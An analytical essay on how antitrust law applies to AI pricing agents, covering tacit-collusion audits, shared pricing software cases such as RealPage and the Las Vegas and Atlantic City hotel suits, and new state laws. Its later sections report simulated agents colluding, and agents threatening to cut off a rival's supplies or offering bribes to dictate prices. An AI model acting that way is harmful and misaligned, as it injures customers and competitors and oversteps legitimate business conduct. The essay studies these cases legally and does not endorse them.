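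In the market with 1,000 customers, a firm earns $337 a day when it and its rival both charge $1.92. It could have earned about $410 by charging $1.66 while its rival stayed at $1.92, so its regret is $73 a day and it fails the test. When both charge $1.47, the firm could not have earned more at any other price, so it passes. The test excludes the rival's later response by design, because fear of retaliation keeps a collusive price high.

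The audit would catch high prices even where no agent punishes price cuts, while Harrington's ban might miss them. It also does not require anyone to understand the model. But a seller must have data on how customers respond to different prices, and an agent that has charged $2.15 for months has very little. The agent would have to try other prices from time to time to show that it was not colluding.

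A bigger difficulty is that incompetent sellers would also fail the test. Lee's GPT sellers would probably have had high regret, because they lost profit by charging more than a monopolist would. Their customers were worse off than under a cartel, so a regulator might want to catch them. But antitrust law has never treated overpricing by mistake as an offence, and a legislature would have to decide whether to make it one.

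### What the Federal Trade Commission could do now

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the most promising existing US law against such pricing because it does not require an agreement. The Commission tried to use it against tacit collusion among makers of lead additives for petrol. The companies announced price increases well in advance, quoted prices that included delivery, and in some cases promised customers the lowest price they gave anyone. The Commission argued that these practices made it easier to keep prices high.

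In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. FTC* (1984), a federal appeals court set aside the Commission's order. It held that without an agreement between companies, the Commission must show at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. A company has an obvious legitimate reason to use an AI agent, which saves it the work of setting prices.

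The Commission would have a better case if the company's prompt told the agent to punish rivals for price cuts, or if managers had read that it was doing so and decided to leave it running. A company that had simply told its agent to make a profit would probably win. Even if it lost, the likely result would be an order to change its conduct, as in the Step N Grip case.

### Public rules inside the market

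The operator of a marketplace could impose its own rules on the agents that trade there. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation where two firms chose how much to produce of two goods. Left alone, the agents tended to divide the market by each specialising in one good, and severe collusion of this kind occurred in 50 per cent of runs.

Adding a written ban on collusion to the prompts did not reliably reduce it. The researchers then published a set of rules with sanctions and had software apply them to the firms' output. A firm that appeared to be dividing the market received a warning, then a fine and finally a suspension, but it could earn back its good standing. Under these rules, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs.

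For such a system to deter a firm that cares only about profit, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate that

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction and S is what the sanction costs the firm. In the earlier example, collusion is worth $114 a day to each firm. If each day of collusion had a one in ten chance of leading to a sanction, the sanction would have to cost at least $1,140.

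The failure of the written ban suggests that companies may be unable to rely on one, but this may not hold everywhere, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion. The sanctions also worked only with an operator that could see every firm's output and knew what competition would look like. A large online marketplace has much of that information and could write similar sanctions into its contracts with sellers without any change in antitrust law. It might have little incentive to do so if its commission rises with the sellers' prices.

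### The case for leaving the law alone

Keppo and colleagues note that companies began using language models for pricing too recently to generate public data at scale. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from simulations with a handful of sellers, fixed costs and no new competitors. Real sellers face changing costs, stock running out and customers who go elsewhere, any of which could make it harder for them to settle on a high price. The models also change quickly, and Lee expects the ranking of models in that experiment to be out of date soon. A law based on how today's models behave could become outdated too.

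An authority could mistake lawful pricing for anticompetitive conduct. Prices at three machines may rise together because the wholesale price of cola went up, or match because the owners are competing. If companies feared liability whenever their software followed a rival's price, some would respond more slowly to price cuts, which would hurt the customers the law is supposed to protect. Testing would also be expensive. Lee needed 176,000 calls to the models to study one simulated market with one prompt, and an authority would have to repeat such work for different products and after each major update.

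A ban would also treat software more harshly than people. A manager may lawfully watch two competitors' prices and keep the company's own price at $2.15. If the law barred an AI agent from doing this, a company might return pricing to the manager and still charge customers $2.15.

The argument for acting is that tacit collusion harms customers as much as a cartel charging the same price, but current law gives them almost no remedy. That argument is stronger if software makes tacit collusion common in markets where people could rarely manage it. The simulations suggest this could happen, especially with two or three sellers, but they cannot show how often it does. Legislators could start by requiring companies that let AI agents set prices to keep their prompts, model versions and price histories. Keeping these records would cost little, and neither Harrington's tests nor a data audit would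 be possible without them.

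## Rivals that use the same pricing software

Competitors may legally watch one another's prices and buy from the same supplier. The law is less clear when that supplier sells them a program that sets prices for all of them. American tenants and hotel guests have been suing over such programs since 2022. Their cases are the nearest precedent for rival companies whose AI agents run on one developer's model.

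Lawyers picture the arrangement as a wheel, with the software company as the hub, the rivals that use its product as the spokes, and an agreement among those rivals as the rim. If there is a rim, the arrangement is a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and the per se rule applies as if the rivals had met in person to fix prices. Otherwise, there are only separate contracts between the software company and each customer. In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema chain was the hub, and the distributors formed the rim when they knowingly went along with the chain's letter. Software customers rarely receive a letter that names their competitors, so the parties usually dispute whether a rim exists.

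### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. Dozens of tenants sued it after ProPublica published an investigation in 2022. The Justice Department brought a civil case against RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's software drew confidential data, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, from the systems landlords use to run their buildings. RealPage used the data to train models that predict supply and demand and to produce rent recommendations for competing landlords.

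A landlord can see the rents its competitors advertise, but not the rents their tenants agree to or how many of their flats will be empty in spring. If it fears that they are about to cut rents, it may cut first. Pricing software with data showing that the competitors' buildings are nearly full can recommend against the cut.

The government alleged under section 1 of the Sherman Act that the landlords and RealPage had agreed to share competitively sensitive information and, as a separate claim, that they had agreed to use the software to align rents. Neither claim required proof that the landlords had settled on a particular rent. Each landlord had signed its own contract with RealPage and, according to the government, had done so knowing that the product was designed to move rents together. The government also accused RealPage under section 2 of monopolising the market for such software,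 alleging that competitors could not match its store of confidential data without making similar deals with landlords.

Prosecutors said that one landlord had told RealPage that it had raised its rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. That figure alone is weak evidence that the software raised rents, since they may have been rising anyway. A lawyer for RealPage told ProPublica that its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The government and RealPage settled in November 2025, so no court decided between these accounts. The main terms are in the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

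| Subject | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| Competitors' confidential data in rent recommendations | Stop using it, with narrow exceptions |
| Competitors' confidential data in training | Use only data at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| Geographic detail in models trained on such data | Go no finer than a state in three existing models, and no finer than the whole country in others |
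| Rejecting a recommendation | Put no obstacle in the landlord's way and offer no reward for accepting |
| Automatic acceptance of recommendations | Make each landlord set its own limits |
| Meetings of landlords | Keep pricing strategies and trends based on confidential data off the agenda |
| Supervision | Accept a monitor for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months |

The 12-month limit suits housing, where one-year leases are the most common. The department noted that the right limits depend on the industry. Vending prices can change daily, so a court might accept a much shorter period for them.

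RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Common Dreams. In the same article, Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. He is right if the landlords have agreed to follow the program. Without such an agreement, a program that reads only advertised rents does what a human manager may lawfully do, though the experiments with AI agents suggest that prices could stay high anyway.

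RealPage had to comply while the settlement awaited court approval, and had 180 days to make most of the software changes. A July 2026 filing by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as entered. The government's case against the landlords has been ending through separate settlements. Courthouse News reports that a judge approved the government's settlement with Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, and that the company also agreed to pay nine states $7 million. Another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for the same amount, and the court entered that judgment in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

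### The Las Vegas hotels

Several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip licensed pricing software from Cendyn. Its main program, GuestRev, recommended room prices at least daily and could upload them automatically. Guests sued Cendyn and the hotels, and lost on appeal in August 2025.

The guests originally alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another to use GuestRev and follow its prices, which would have been a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The trial judge found too few facts to support this claim, and the guests abandoned it on appeal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit therefore assumed that the hotels had no such agreement. It had to decide only their other claim, that Cendyn's separate licence with each hotel violated section 1 because prices rose after the hotels signed.

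The court accepted that each licence was an agreement, then asked whether any licence restrained trade in the relevant market, hotel rooms on the Strip. A licence was not a horizontal agreement, because Cendyn does not run hotels. More surprisingly, the court held that it was not a vertical one either, because it did not consider pricing software an input into a hotel room. It compared Cendyn to a tax adviser, who may affect a hotel's profits without helping to supply rooms, so a licence looked like an ordinary sales contract.

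The court then found that the licences didn't weaken the hotels' incentive to compete. It imagined a research firm that tells every hotel on the Strip what guests want. If the hotels all learn that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino, they may all start charging for a later check-out, but each can still win customers by offering a better deal than its neighbours. The licences didn't limit the hotels' ability to compete either, since a hotel could reject GuestRev's prices or use other software. The guests pointed out that Cendyn had advertised that hotels accepted 90 per cent of recommendations, but the court replied that a hotel might accept them because it trusted the advice.

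The guests also argued that the court should judge the licences together. The court refused because none of the licences restrained competition in hotel rooms and a business may raise its own prices. Since it found no restraint, it did not go on to apply the rule of reason.

This ruling is narrower than its result suggests. In footnotes, the court said that its analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information with their competitors, which the guests had not alleged. It added that hotels would still be fixing prices if they agreed among themselves to follow non-binding recommendations. It also left open whether a company restrains trade by giving a third party the power to set its prices.

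The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing*, 2025). The Supreme Court then refused to take it in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026). Its refusal does not mean it agrees with the decision.

### The same software in Atlantic City

Guests of casino-hotels in Atlantic City, New Jersey, sued over the same Cendyn products. A trial judge dismissed their case too, partly because it resembled the one in Las Vegas. Glad cited that dismissal in May 2026 as an example of a case without a rim. Two months later an appeals court reversed the dismissal.

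In the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the guests made the allegation that was missing in *Gibson*. They alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn confidential prices and occupancy figures, that the software combined them with competing hotels' figures, and that every hotel knew this. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90 per cent of the resulting recommendations, that staff needed special permission to override a price, and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so.

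The trial judge had found no parallel conduct because the hotels adopted the software over 14 years. The Third Circuit considered this irrelevant, since the alleged conspiracy was the hotels' joint use of the software from 2018 onwards. It also held that guests need not explain how a secret algorithm combines data before they have access to the defendants' records. The hotels' right to reject a price did not defeat the claim at this stage, because companies that agree on prices are fixing them, even if they do not always charge those prices.

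For plus factors, the court relied heavily on the economics of casinos. A casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, because guests also gamble. In 2017, casinos brought in about 72 per cent of the Atlantic City industry's revenue and rooms only 11 per cent. The guests alleged that between 2017 and 2019 occupancy fell by 8 per cent while room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. A Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes with fierce competition. The judges said they could think of no explanation for the pricing other than collusion.

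That goes too far. The hotels might have learned that guests who came for cheap rooms gambled little, or each might have kept its price up because it feared the others would retaliate. The Ninth Circuit had treated a similar shift in Las Vegas, from filling rooms to raising profits, as ordinary business. But a complaint only has to make an agreement plausible, and the Third Circuit had more than prices to consider.

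To explain why pooled data matters, the court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether "a guy named Bob" could lawfully collect confidential pricing plans from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge. If Bob may not do it, an algorithm probably may not either. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, had asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using identical spreadsheets. The court answered that such spreadsheets do not pass competitors' secrets from one user to another.

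The Las Vegas guests had given up their claim of an agreement among the hotels and had not alleged pooling of confidential data, while the Atlantic City guests alleged both. This makes the two appeals courts' decisions easier to reconcile than Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*. They see a possible conflict that could bring the issue to the Supreme Court. Holland & Knight (2026), by contrast, find an emerging consensus that claims tend to survive if plaintiffs allege pooled confidential data and to fail if they do not.

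Neither court decided what Cendyn's software does. The products in the two cases were largely the same, so the allegations about pooling may turn out to be wrong. As Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) stresses, the Atlantic City ruling does not make the software unlawful. It lets the guests continue their case and find out how the software works.

### Silence in a shared system in Europe

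The leading European case, *Eturas*, involved a much simpler program. Travel agencies in Lithuania sold holidays through a common booking system called E-TURAS. In August 2009 its administrator sent them a message through the system saying that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent, and then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still give larger discounts by taking extra technical steps, but most said nothing about the change. The Lithuanian competition authority fined the administrator and the agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

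The Court of Justice held that sending a message does not by itself prove that anyone read it, so other evidence must support that conclusion. Once an agency knew of the cap, however, a court could presume that it took part in a concerted practice unless it had distanced itself. The agencies did not know who else had received the message, so they could not be expected to send an objection to every competitor. Objecting clearly to the administrator or reporting to the authorities was enough. An agency could also rebut the presumption in other ways, such as by showing that it had regularly given discounts above the cap.

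American plaintiffs would have no such presumption. The difference matters for companies that use shared software, because a vendor can change every customer's settings overnight and most will never reply.

The UK may soon have a case about data alone. In 2026 the CMA opened an investigation involving hotel chains and CoStar, an American property-data company. CoStar owns STR, a service that collects room rates and occupancy figures from hotels and sells them comparisons with groups of their competitors. Exchanging competitively sensitive information can itself infringe the Chapter I prohibition, so the CMA does not need to show that any hotels agreed on a room rate. Much would depend on how old and detailed the figures were. Hotels have used such benchmarks openly for decades, and the opening of an investigation does not mean that they broke the law.

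### New laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) amended the state's Cartwright Act from 1 January 2026, adding two prohibitions concerning a "common pricing algorithm". The definition, as quoted in the law firm Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, covers any methodology "used by two or more persons" that "uses competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price. It includes public as well as confidential data, so it extends well beyond where American courts have been drawing the line.

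The prohibitions are narrower. The first subsection of AB 325 bars anyone from using or distributing such an algorithm "as part of" a contract, combination or conspiracy that violates the Cartwright Act. Such conspiracies were already illegal, and plaintiffs still have to prove one. But the word "distribute" makes clear that a software company can be a defendant.

The other prohibition applies without any conspiracy. A person who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm may not coerce another "to set or adopt a recommended price". The Act does not define "coerce". A vendor that cut off customers for rejecting its prices would presumably be covered. It is less clear whether Cendyn's alleged scores and override permissions, or a discount for customers who accept every price, would count as coercion. The ban also covers users of the algorithm, so it could apply if an AI agent puts pressure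 on a dependent competitor.

AB 325 makes it easier to start a case too. Plaintiffs must plausibly allege a conspiracy, but they need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". This rule applies to every Cartwright Act claim, whether or not it involves an algorithm, and Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) describes it as more permissive than the federal standard. The advantage may be smaller in practice because defendants can move many large class actions into federal court, where judges normally apply federal pleading rules even to state claims.

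New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It targets software with a "coordinating function", which means it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. Using the information to train an algorithm counts as processing. If a landlord knowingly or with reckless disregard sets rents based on such recommendations, the law treats this as an agreement not to compete.

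A tenant in New York therefore does not have to prove that the landlords agreed with one another, which is the hardest part of a hub-and-spoke case. The law treats landlords as having agreed if they knowingly or recklessly use the software. Its definition also makes no exception for public data. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates the right to free speech.

### When a shared model carries rivals' data

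Suppose Vendings and Stuff and its two rivals all use AI agents that run on Claude, and all three charge $2.15 for a drink that would cost $1.80 under competition. Whether customers have a claim depends mainly on what information from the other two companies reaches each agent.

Glad said a language model "could become the collusive hub" if it is trained on users' inputs, those inputs include confidential economic data, and competing users know this. Most AI providers, according to Glad, train their models on users' inputs by default. Glad's test is whether each company understood that its data would shape the advice its competitors received and relied on.

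A general-purpose model is unlikely to meet that test. Developers have generally promised business customers not to train on their data without permission. Even if the three companies' price lists entered the training data, they would be a tiny part of it, and the prices would probably have changed in the months before a new model reached the companies' agents. RealPage's software, in contrast, used confidential data from local competitors each time it recommended a rent.

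A more realistic hub is a software vendor that builds a vending agent on Claude and sells it to all three companies. Suppose the vendor keeps every customer's sales, stock and planned prices in one database, which each agent consults before setting a price. Every price then depends on rivals' confidential data, even though Claude itself has learned nothing from it. Apart from the narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer run its product this way, even with data that is years old.

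Customers in an American court would still have to show a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. Following the Atlantic City case, they would allege that each company knew its rivals' data was in the database and knew that its rivals knew this too. A sentence in the vendor's sales brochure might be enough to get the case started. If the customers then proved that the three companies had a common understanding that they would price this way, the per se rule would apply. The Justice Department argued in a 2025 brief that this rule can cover competitors' "joint use of a common pricing algorithm" even if they do not all use it in the same way, according to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*.

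The companies would find it harder than the Las Vegas hotels did to rely on their freedom to reject a price, because GuestRev made recommendations, while an AI agent itself changes the price on the machine. Customers would argue that the companies accepted every price, not just 90 per cent of them. The companies would answer that they wanted to save work, and that following an unsupervised agent does not show a commitment to competitors. *Gibson* does not settle this, because the court expressly declined to address binding delegation of prices.

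If the vendor pooled the data secretly, the companies agreed to nothing, and section 1 would be hard to apply even to the vendor, which cannot conspire alone. The Federal Trade Commission might act against the vendor under section 5. The companies could also sue the vendor for misusing their confidential information, but that would not repay the customers who bought drinks at $2.15.

A vendor can coordinate prices without any data. For example, it could add a line to every agent's system prompt forbidding prices below $2.00 and announce the change in an email to its customers. These facts would be very close to those in *Eturas*. A European company that read the email and left the line in place would have to rebut a presumption that it was taking part in the coordination. In the United States, the email would resemble the letter in *Interstate Circuit* if the companies acted on it knowing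 that their rivals had received it too.

California's coercion ban would apply most naturally if the vendor stopped its customers from deleting the line. The vendor could still argue that the definition of a common pricing algorithm covers software that sets prices, but the ban itself concerns a "recommended price", and an autonomous agent recommends nothing before it acts. Legislators evidently had in mind a tool like RealPage's, where a person accepts the recommended price. A court would probably reject the vendor's argument, because otherwise a vendor could avoid the ban by taking more control over its customers' prices.

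### When a shared model only reasons alike

Now suppose each company built its own agent on Claude, and no data or instructions pass between them. Each agent watches the other machines, reasons in much the same way and arrives at a price of $2.15. *Gibson* protects the companies here more clearly than any earlier case. They bought a similar service independently, and section 1 does not require a business to avoid a good supplier because its competitors already use it.

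The court's comparison with market research is weaker when a model sets the price. A hotel can learn what guests want from research about late check-outs, but not how other hotels will respond to a price cut. A company that knows its rivals use the same model can learn a good deal about their likely response by testing its own agent.

An agent might also reason that its rival is effectively a copy of itself. In the earlier example with 1,000 customers, a firm profits from cutting its price to $1.66 only if its rival stays at $1.92. An agent that expects its copy to make the same cut at the same moment has less reason to try it. Two such agents could keep prices high without communicating or even threatening retaliation. A US court would almost certainly find no agreement, because neither company had communicated anything to the other.

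No one knows how often this would happen. In Lee's experiment, markets split between Claude and Gemini were more profitable than markets with only Claude sellers, and markets with only DeepSeek sellers were much less profitable. Sharing a model was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices, so a rule that forced competitors to use different models might not help customers.

The statutes add less than their definitions suggest. If two companies use Claude agents that read competitors' public prices and set their own, Claude could well be a "common pricing algorithm" under California law. Each company would argue that the algorithm is its whole agent, including the prompt, and that no other company uses that agent. Legislative staff thought companies using their own pricing software would be unaffected, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for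 Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), but that does not settle whether an agent built on a rented model counts as a company's own software. The dispute may not matter much, because neither prohibition applies without a conspiracy or coercion.

New York's law might go further, though only for landlords. An AI agent that gathers rents from several competitors' websites, analyses them and proposes a rent arguably performs a coordinating function, even if one landlord built it for its own use. A court could avoid that reading by holding that the law covers only software that collects information supplied by landlords, not software that reads public adverts. If the court accepted the broader reading, landlords' AI agents could not use competitors' advertised rents to propose a rent, as letting managers routinely do with a newspaper or a search engine.

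The companies would lose this protection if they chose the model together. The Ninth Circuit wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" violate section 1 if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations. The owners of the three machines would be making such an agreement if they met and decided to switch to the same Claude-based agent because it avoids price wars, even though no agent ever saw a rival's data. A developer would give plaintiffs a useful plus factor if it advertised its agent to competitors as a way to stop undercutting one another, as Cendyn's executive allegedly did.

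### When agents on one model write to each other

If the three agents agree on $2.15 by email, customers can sue over an ordinary price-fixing agreement without needing a hub-and-spoke theory. California's first prohibition would also apply if the model counts as a common pricing algorithm, but it would add little to an ordinary Cartwright Act claim.

The shared supplier matters more for proof. When each company runs its own system, plaintiffs have to piece the conversation together from several defendants' records, and any defendant may have deleted its part. A vendor that hosts all three agents may hold a timestamped record of every message and price change, which plaintiffs could obtain with a single subpoena. The vendor could also detect the cartel before anyone sued. If it read the messages and kept delivering them, it would find it much harder to claim that it had merely supplied software.

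## An AI agent that threatens to cut off a rival's supplies

A company can influence a competitor's prices without any shared software if it controls the competitor's supplies. In the test that Anthropic described in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became a competitor's wholesaler, then tried to dictate the competitor's prices by threatening to cut off its supplies. A threat does not need the other side's consent, so cartel law may not reach it. The rules on monopolies, resale prices and supply contracts matter more.

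### How the agents used wholesaling

The competitor was an older Claude model, either Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not say whether Mythos Preview demanded a minimum or a maximum price, or whether the competitor gave in. The outcome of a real case could depend on both facts. Petersson told Latent Space that the agent had "dictated" the competitor's prices, but Anthropic described this only as the purpose of the threat.

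A minimum price seems more likely, because the prompt rewarded profit relative to rivals and customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine. A competitor that had to charge $2.15 would lose most of its customers to a machine charging $2.14. A maximum price would instead limit the competitor's margin. Suppose Vendings and Stuff's agent buys bottles for $1.50, sells them to the rival for $1.70 and forbids it to charge more than $1.80. The rival earns 10 cents a bottle and has to sell 20 bottles a day to cover the $2 daily fee for its location.

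It is also unclear how the competitor became dependent. The agents in the Arena share the same suppliers, so the competitor could presumably have ordered from them directly. It may have been short of cash, or it may have wanted stock without waiting for a delivery. Petersson said that Opus 4.6 had earlier exploited another agent's desperate situation. Such dependence might last only a few days, and several of the rules below apply only if the victim had no reasonable alternative.

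Andon Labs found no such power-seeking by Opus 4.8 in May 2026, but found it again in Fable 5 less than two weeks later. According to Andon Labs, Fable 5 reasoned that it could make money by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A company that only makes such a plan breaks no competition rule, but the plan would be important evidence if the company later carried it out.

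Miranda (2026), in *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar*, reports that Claude Opus 5 used threats and bribes to maintain price pacts. In its first messages as a wholesaler, it offered discounts on bulk purchases if the buyer kept to set retail prices. GPT-5.6 Sol refused and repeatedly reported it to the simulation's management. According to TechRepublic, every report received the same automated reply, and nobody intervened.

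Clearly instructing an agent not to coerce might prevent some of this. TechRepublic also describes the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI models manage other AI models. Telling the models not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. A wholesaler has a different kind of power from a manager, so the result may not apply to wholesalers, but a deployer could easily try the same instruction.

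### Why a few vending machines are not a monopoly

In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), a supplier of a shock-absorbing material told a distributor to give up one product line if it wanted to keep another. The distributor refused, lost both lines and went out of business. A jury found attempted monopolisation, and the appeals court held that the jury could infer the danger of a monopoly from the supplier's unfair conduct. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a plaintiff must define the market and show that the defendant had a realistic chance of monopolising it, however badly the defendant behaved.

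The usual way to define a market is to ask whether a single owner of all the products in it could profitably raise the price by about 5 per cent. Suppose three machines together sell 300 bottles a day at $1.80. Each bottle costs $1.50, so the total profit is $90 a day. If one company owned all three machines and charged $1.89, it would make 39 cents a bottle and need to sell 231 bottles to make $90. The increase would therefore reduce profit if 70 or more customers went to the corner shop instead. On a busy street that many probably would, so the market has to include the shop and, for the same reason, nearby cafés and supermarkets.

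If all these sellers together sell 5,000 cold drinks a day, a machine that sells 100 has 2 per cent of the market. Controlling the rival's price would bring another 2 per cent under its influence. In *Alcoa* (1945), Judge Learned Hand considered 90 per cent enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent doubtful and 33 per cent certainly too little. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes San Francisco, accepted in *Rebel Oil v. Atlantic Richfield* (1995) that 44 per cent could support a claim of attempted monopolization if new competitors could not easily enter and existing ones could not expand. Vendings and Stuff is far below all of these figures, even with the rival's share added.

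The same threat could be illegal further up the supply chain. Suppose the vending operators in a region buy 50,000 cases of drinks a month, and 35,000 of them, or 70 per cent, come from a wholesaler that also runs its own machines. If other wholesalers have no spare refrigerated storage and the bottlers will not deliver to small customers, the operators cannot replace those cases. The wholesaler's AI agent then threatens to cut off their supplies unless they charge at least $2.15 a drink, while the wholesaler's own machines charge $2.00. Customers would move to the wholesaler's machines, and the wholesaler could gain power over retail sales as well as wholesale supply.

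An even clearer violation would be a threat to cut off any operator that bought from a new wholesaler. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the dominant newspaper in an Ohio town refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station. The Supreme Court held that this was attempted monopolisation. The newspaper's threat harmed competition because it kept customers away from the newcomer. It is more complicated to explain how a wholesaler's threat about prices excludes anyone.

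The motive matters for attempted monopolisation, which requires a specific intent to monopolise. For monopolisation, a plaintiff must show that the company deliberately gained or kept its power through exclusionary conduct, and courts generally infer this from the conduct. Fable 5's reasoning about controlling the supply chain might help to prove intent if a court attributed it to the deployer. But that reasoning concerned one customer, and under *Spectrum Sports* evidence of intent cannot make up for a 2 per cent market share.

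### Refusing to supply a competitor

American companies are usually free to stop dealing with a customer. The soap maker Colgate told its dealers what to charge and refused to supply dealers who charged less. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a company with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly may choose its customers and announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. Vendings and Stuff could therefore announce that it will not supply anyone who charges less than $2.15, and follow that policy.

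Even a monopolist seldom has to help its rivals. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement and refused to sell its rival any lift tickets, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the larger company because a jury could conclude that it had given up sales and its customers' goodwill to weaken a smaller competitor.

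In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court said *Aspen* was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon had allegedly given rival telephone companies poor access to its network, but it dealt with them only because regulation required it to. On this point Mythos Preview's conduct is closer to *Aspen*, because the agent had chosen to supply its competitor and presumably made money by doing so.

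After *Trinko*, courts have generally asked whether the refusal to supply made sense only as a way of harming the competitor. The prompt's goal of outperforming rivals would help the plaintiff, but the agent's profit margins might not. The agent earns 20 cents on each bottle it sells to the rival for $1.70, but 65 cents on each bottle it sells from its own machine for $2.15. It would therefore recover the profit lost by cutting off the rival if about a third of the rival's customers switched to its machine. More than that probably would, because the two machines sell identical drinks at the same location. The company could then argue that it stopped supplying the rival to win those customers, which is an ordinary business reason.

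European law is less tolerant of a dominant supplier. In *United Brands* (1978), the company behind Chiquita bananas stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had promoted a competing brand. The Court of Justice found the company dominant with a share of 40 to 45 per cent, and held that a dominant company may not cut off a long-standing customer that keeps to normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. The European Commission would not have to prove that the supplier had sacrificed profit or wanted to destroy anyone, although it could use such evidence. The rule would still not apply to a machine with 2 per cent of the market.

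### When the rival gives in

A threat that works can produce an agreement, and section 1 of the Sherman Act then applies even without a monopoly. The facts of *Monsanto* (1984) closely resemble those in the Arena. There was evidence that Monsanto had threatened not to supply price-cutting distributors with enough of its new corn herbicide unless they charged its suggested prices. When one distributor resisted, Monsanto complained to the distributor's parent company, which told the distributor to comply. The distributor then assured Monsanto that it would. The Supreme Court thought a jury could find an agreement from this evidence.

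The Court also said that a distributor does not enter an agreement by silently deciding on its own to follow a supplier's prices because it fears losing its supplies. To prove an agreement, the plaintiff has to show that the supplier sought the distributor's assent and that the distributor communicated it.

The case could depend on how the rival responds. If it answers the threat with "Understood, I will charge $2.15 from Monday", the plaintiff has evidence of both the demand and the acceptance. If it changes its price without replying, the agent's company can rely on *Colgate*, though its defence would be weaker than that of a manufacturer with a published policy. In *United States v. Parke, Davis* (1960), the Supreme Court held that a drug company had gone beyond a simple refusal to sell when it used wholesalers to put pressure on retailers and sought assurances that they would stop advertising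 discounts. An AI agent that emails a threat to one customer and waits for an answer also goes beyond a simple refusal to sell, because it is bargaining.

Opus 5's discount would be easier to classify than Mythos Preview's threat. A buyer that orders at the lower price, knowing that the discount depends on its retail prices, accepts the condition by placing the order. Sol refused, so it made no such agreement, and its deployer would have a good record to show a court. Opus 5's deployer would still have made an invitation that the Federal Trade Commission could challenge.

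The Seventh Circuit held in *MCM Partners v. Andrews-Bartlett* (1995) that companies can conspire even if some of them join reluctantly or because of coercion. A rival that agreed reluctantly could therefore owe damages to customers who paid too much. It could also sue the company that threatened it. In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), the Supreme Court let dealers challenge restrictions in franchise agreements they had signed. For these civil claims, neither the rival nor its customers would have to prove why the AI agent wanted to control the price.

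### Minimum and maximum resale prices

For most of the twentieth century, a supplier that agreed a minimum resale price with a retailer broke the law automatically. The Supreme Court changed that in *Leegin v. PSKS* (2007), deciding by five votes to four that the rule of reason should apply. Leegin, which made belts and handbags, had stopped supplying a Texas shop that discounted its goods by 20 per cent. The Court reasoned that a minimum price can keep discounters that don't spend money on service from undercutting retailers that do.

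That justification hardly applies to a vending machine, because customers don't need a demonstration before buying a can of cola. But under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement probably harmed competition in a properly defined market. Since the machines sell only 4 per cent of the drinks sold nearby, the claim would probably fail before the company had to justify the agreement.

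The Supreme Court moved maximum resale prices to the rule of reason earlier, in *State Oil v. Khan* (1997). Barkat Khan leased a petrol station and could charge more than his supplier's suggested price, but he had to give the supplier the extra. The Court observed that low prices benefit customers and that a supplier may want to stop a local retailer from charging too much. If Mythos Preview demanded a maximum price, customers would probably have no overcharge to claim.

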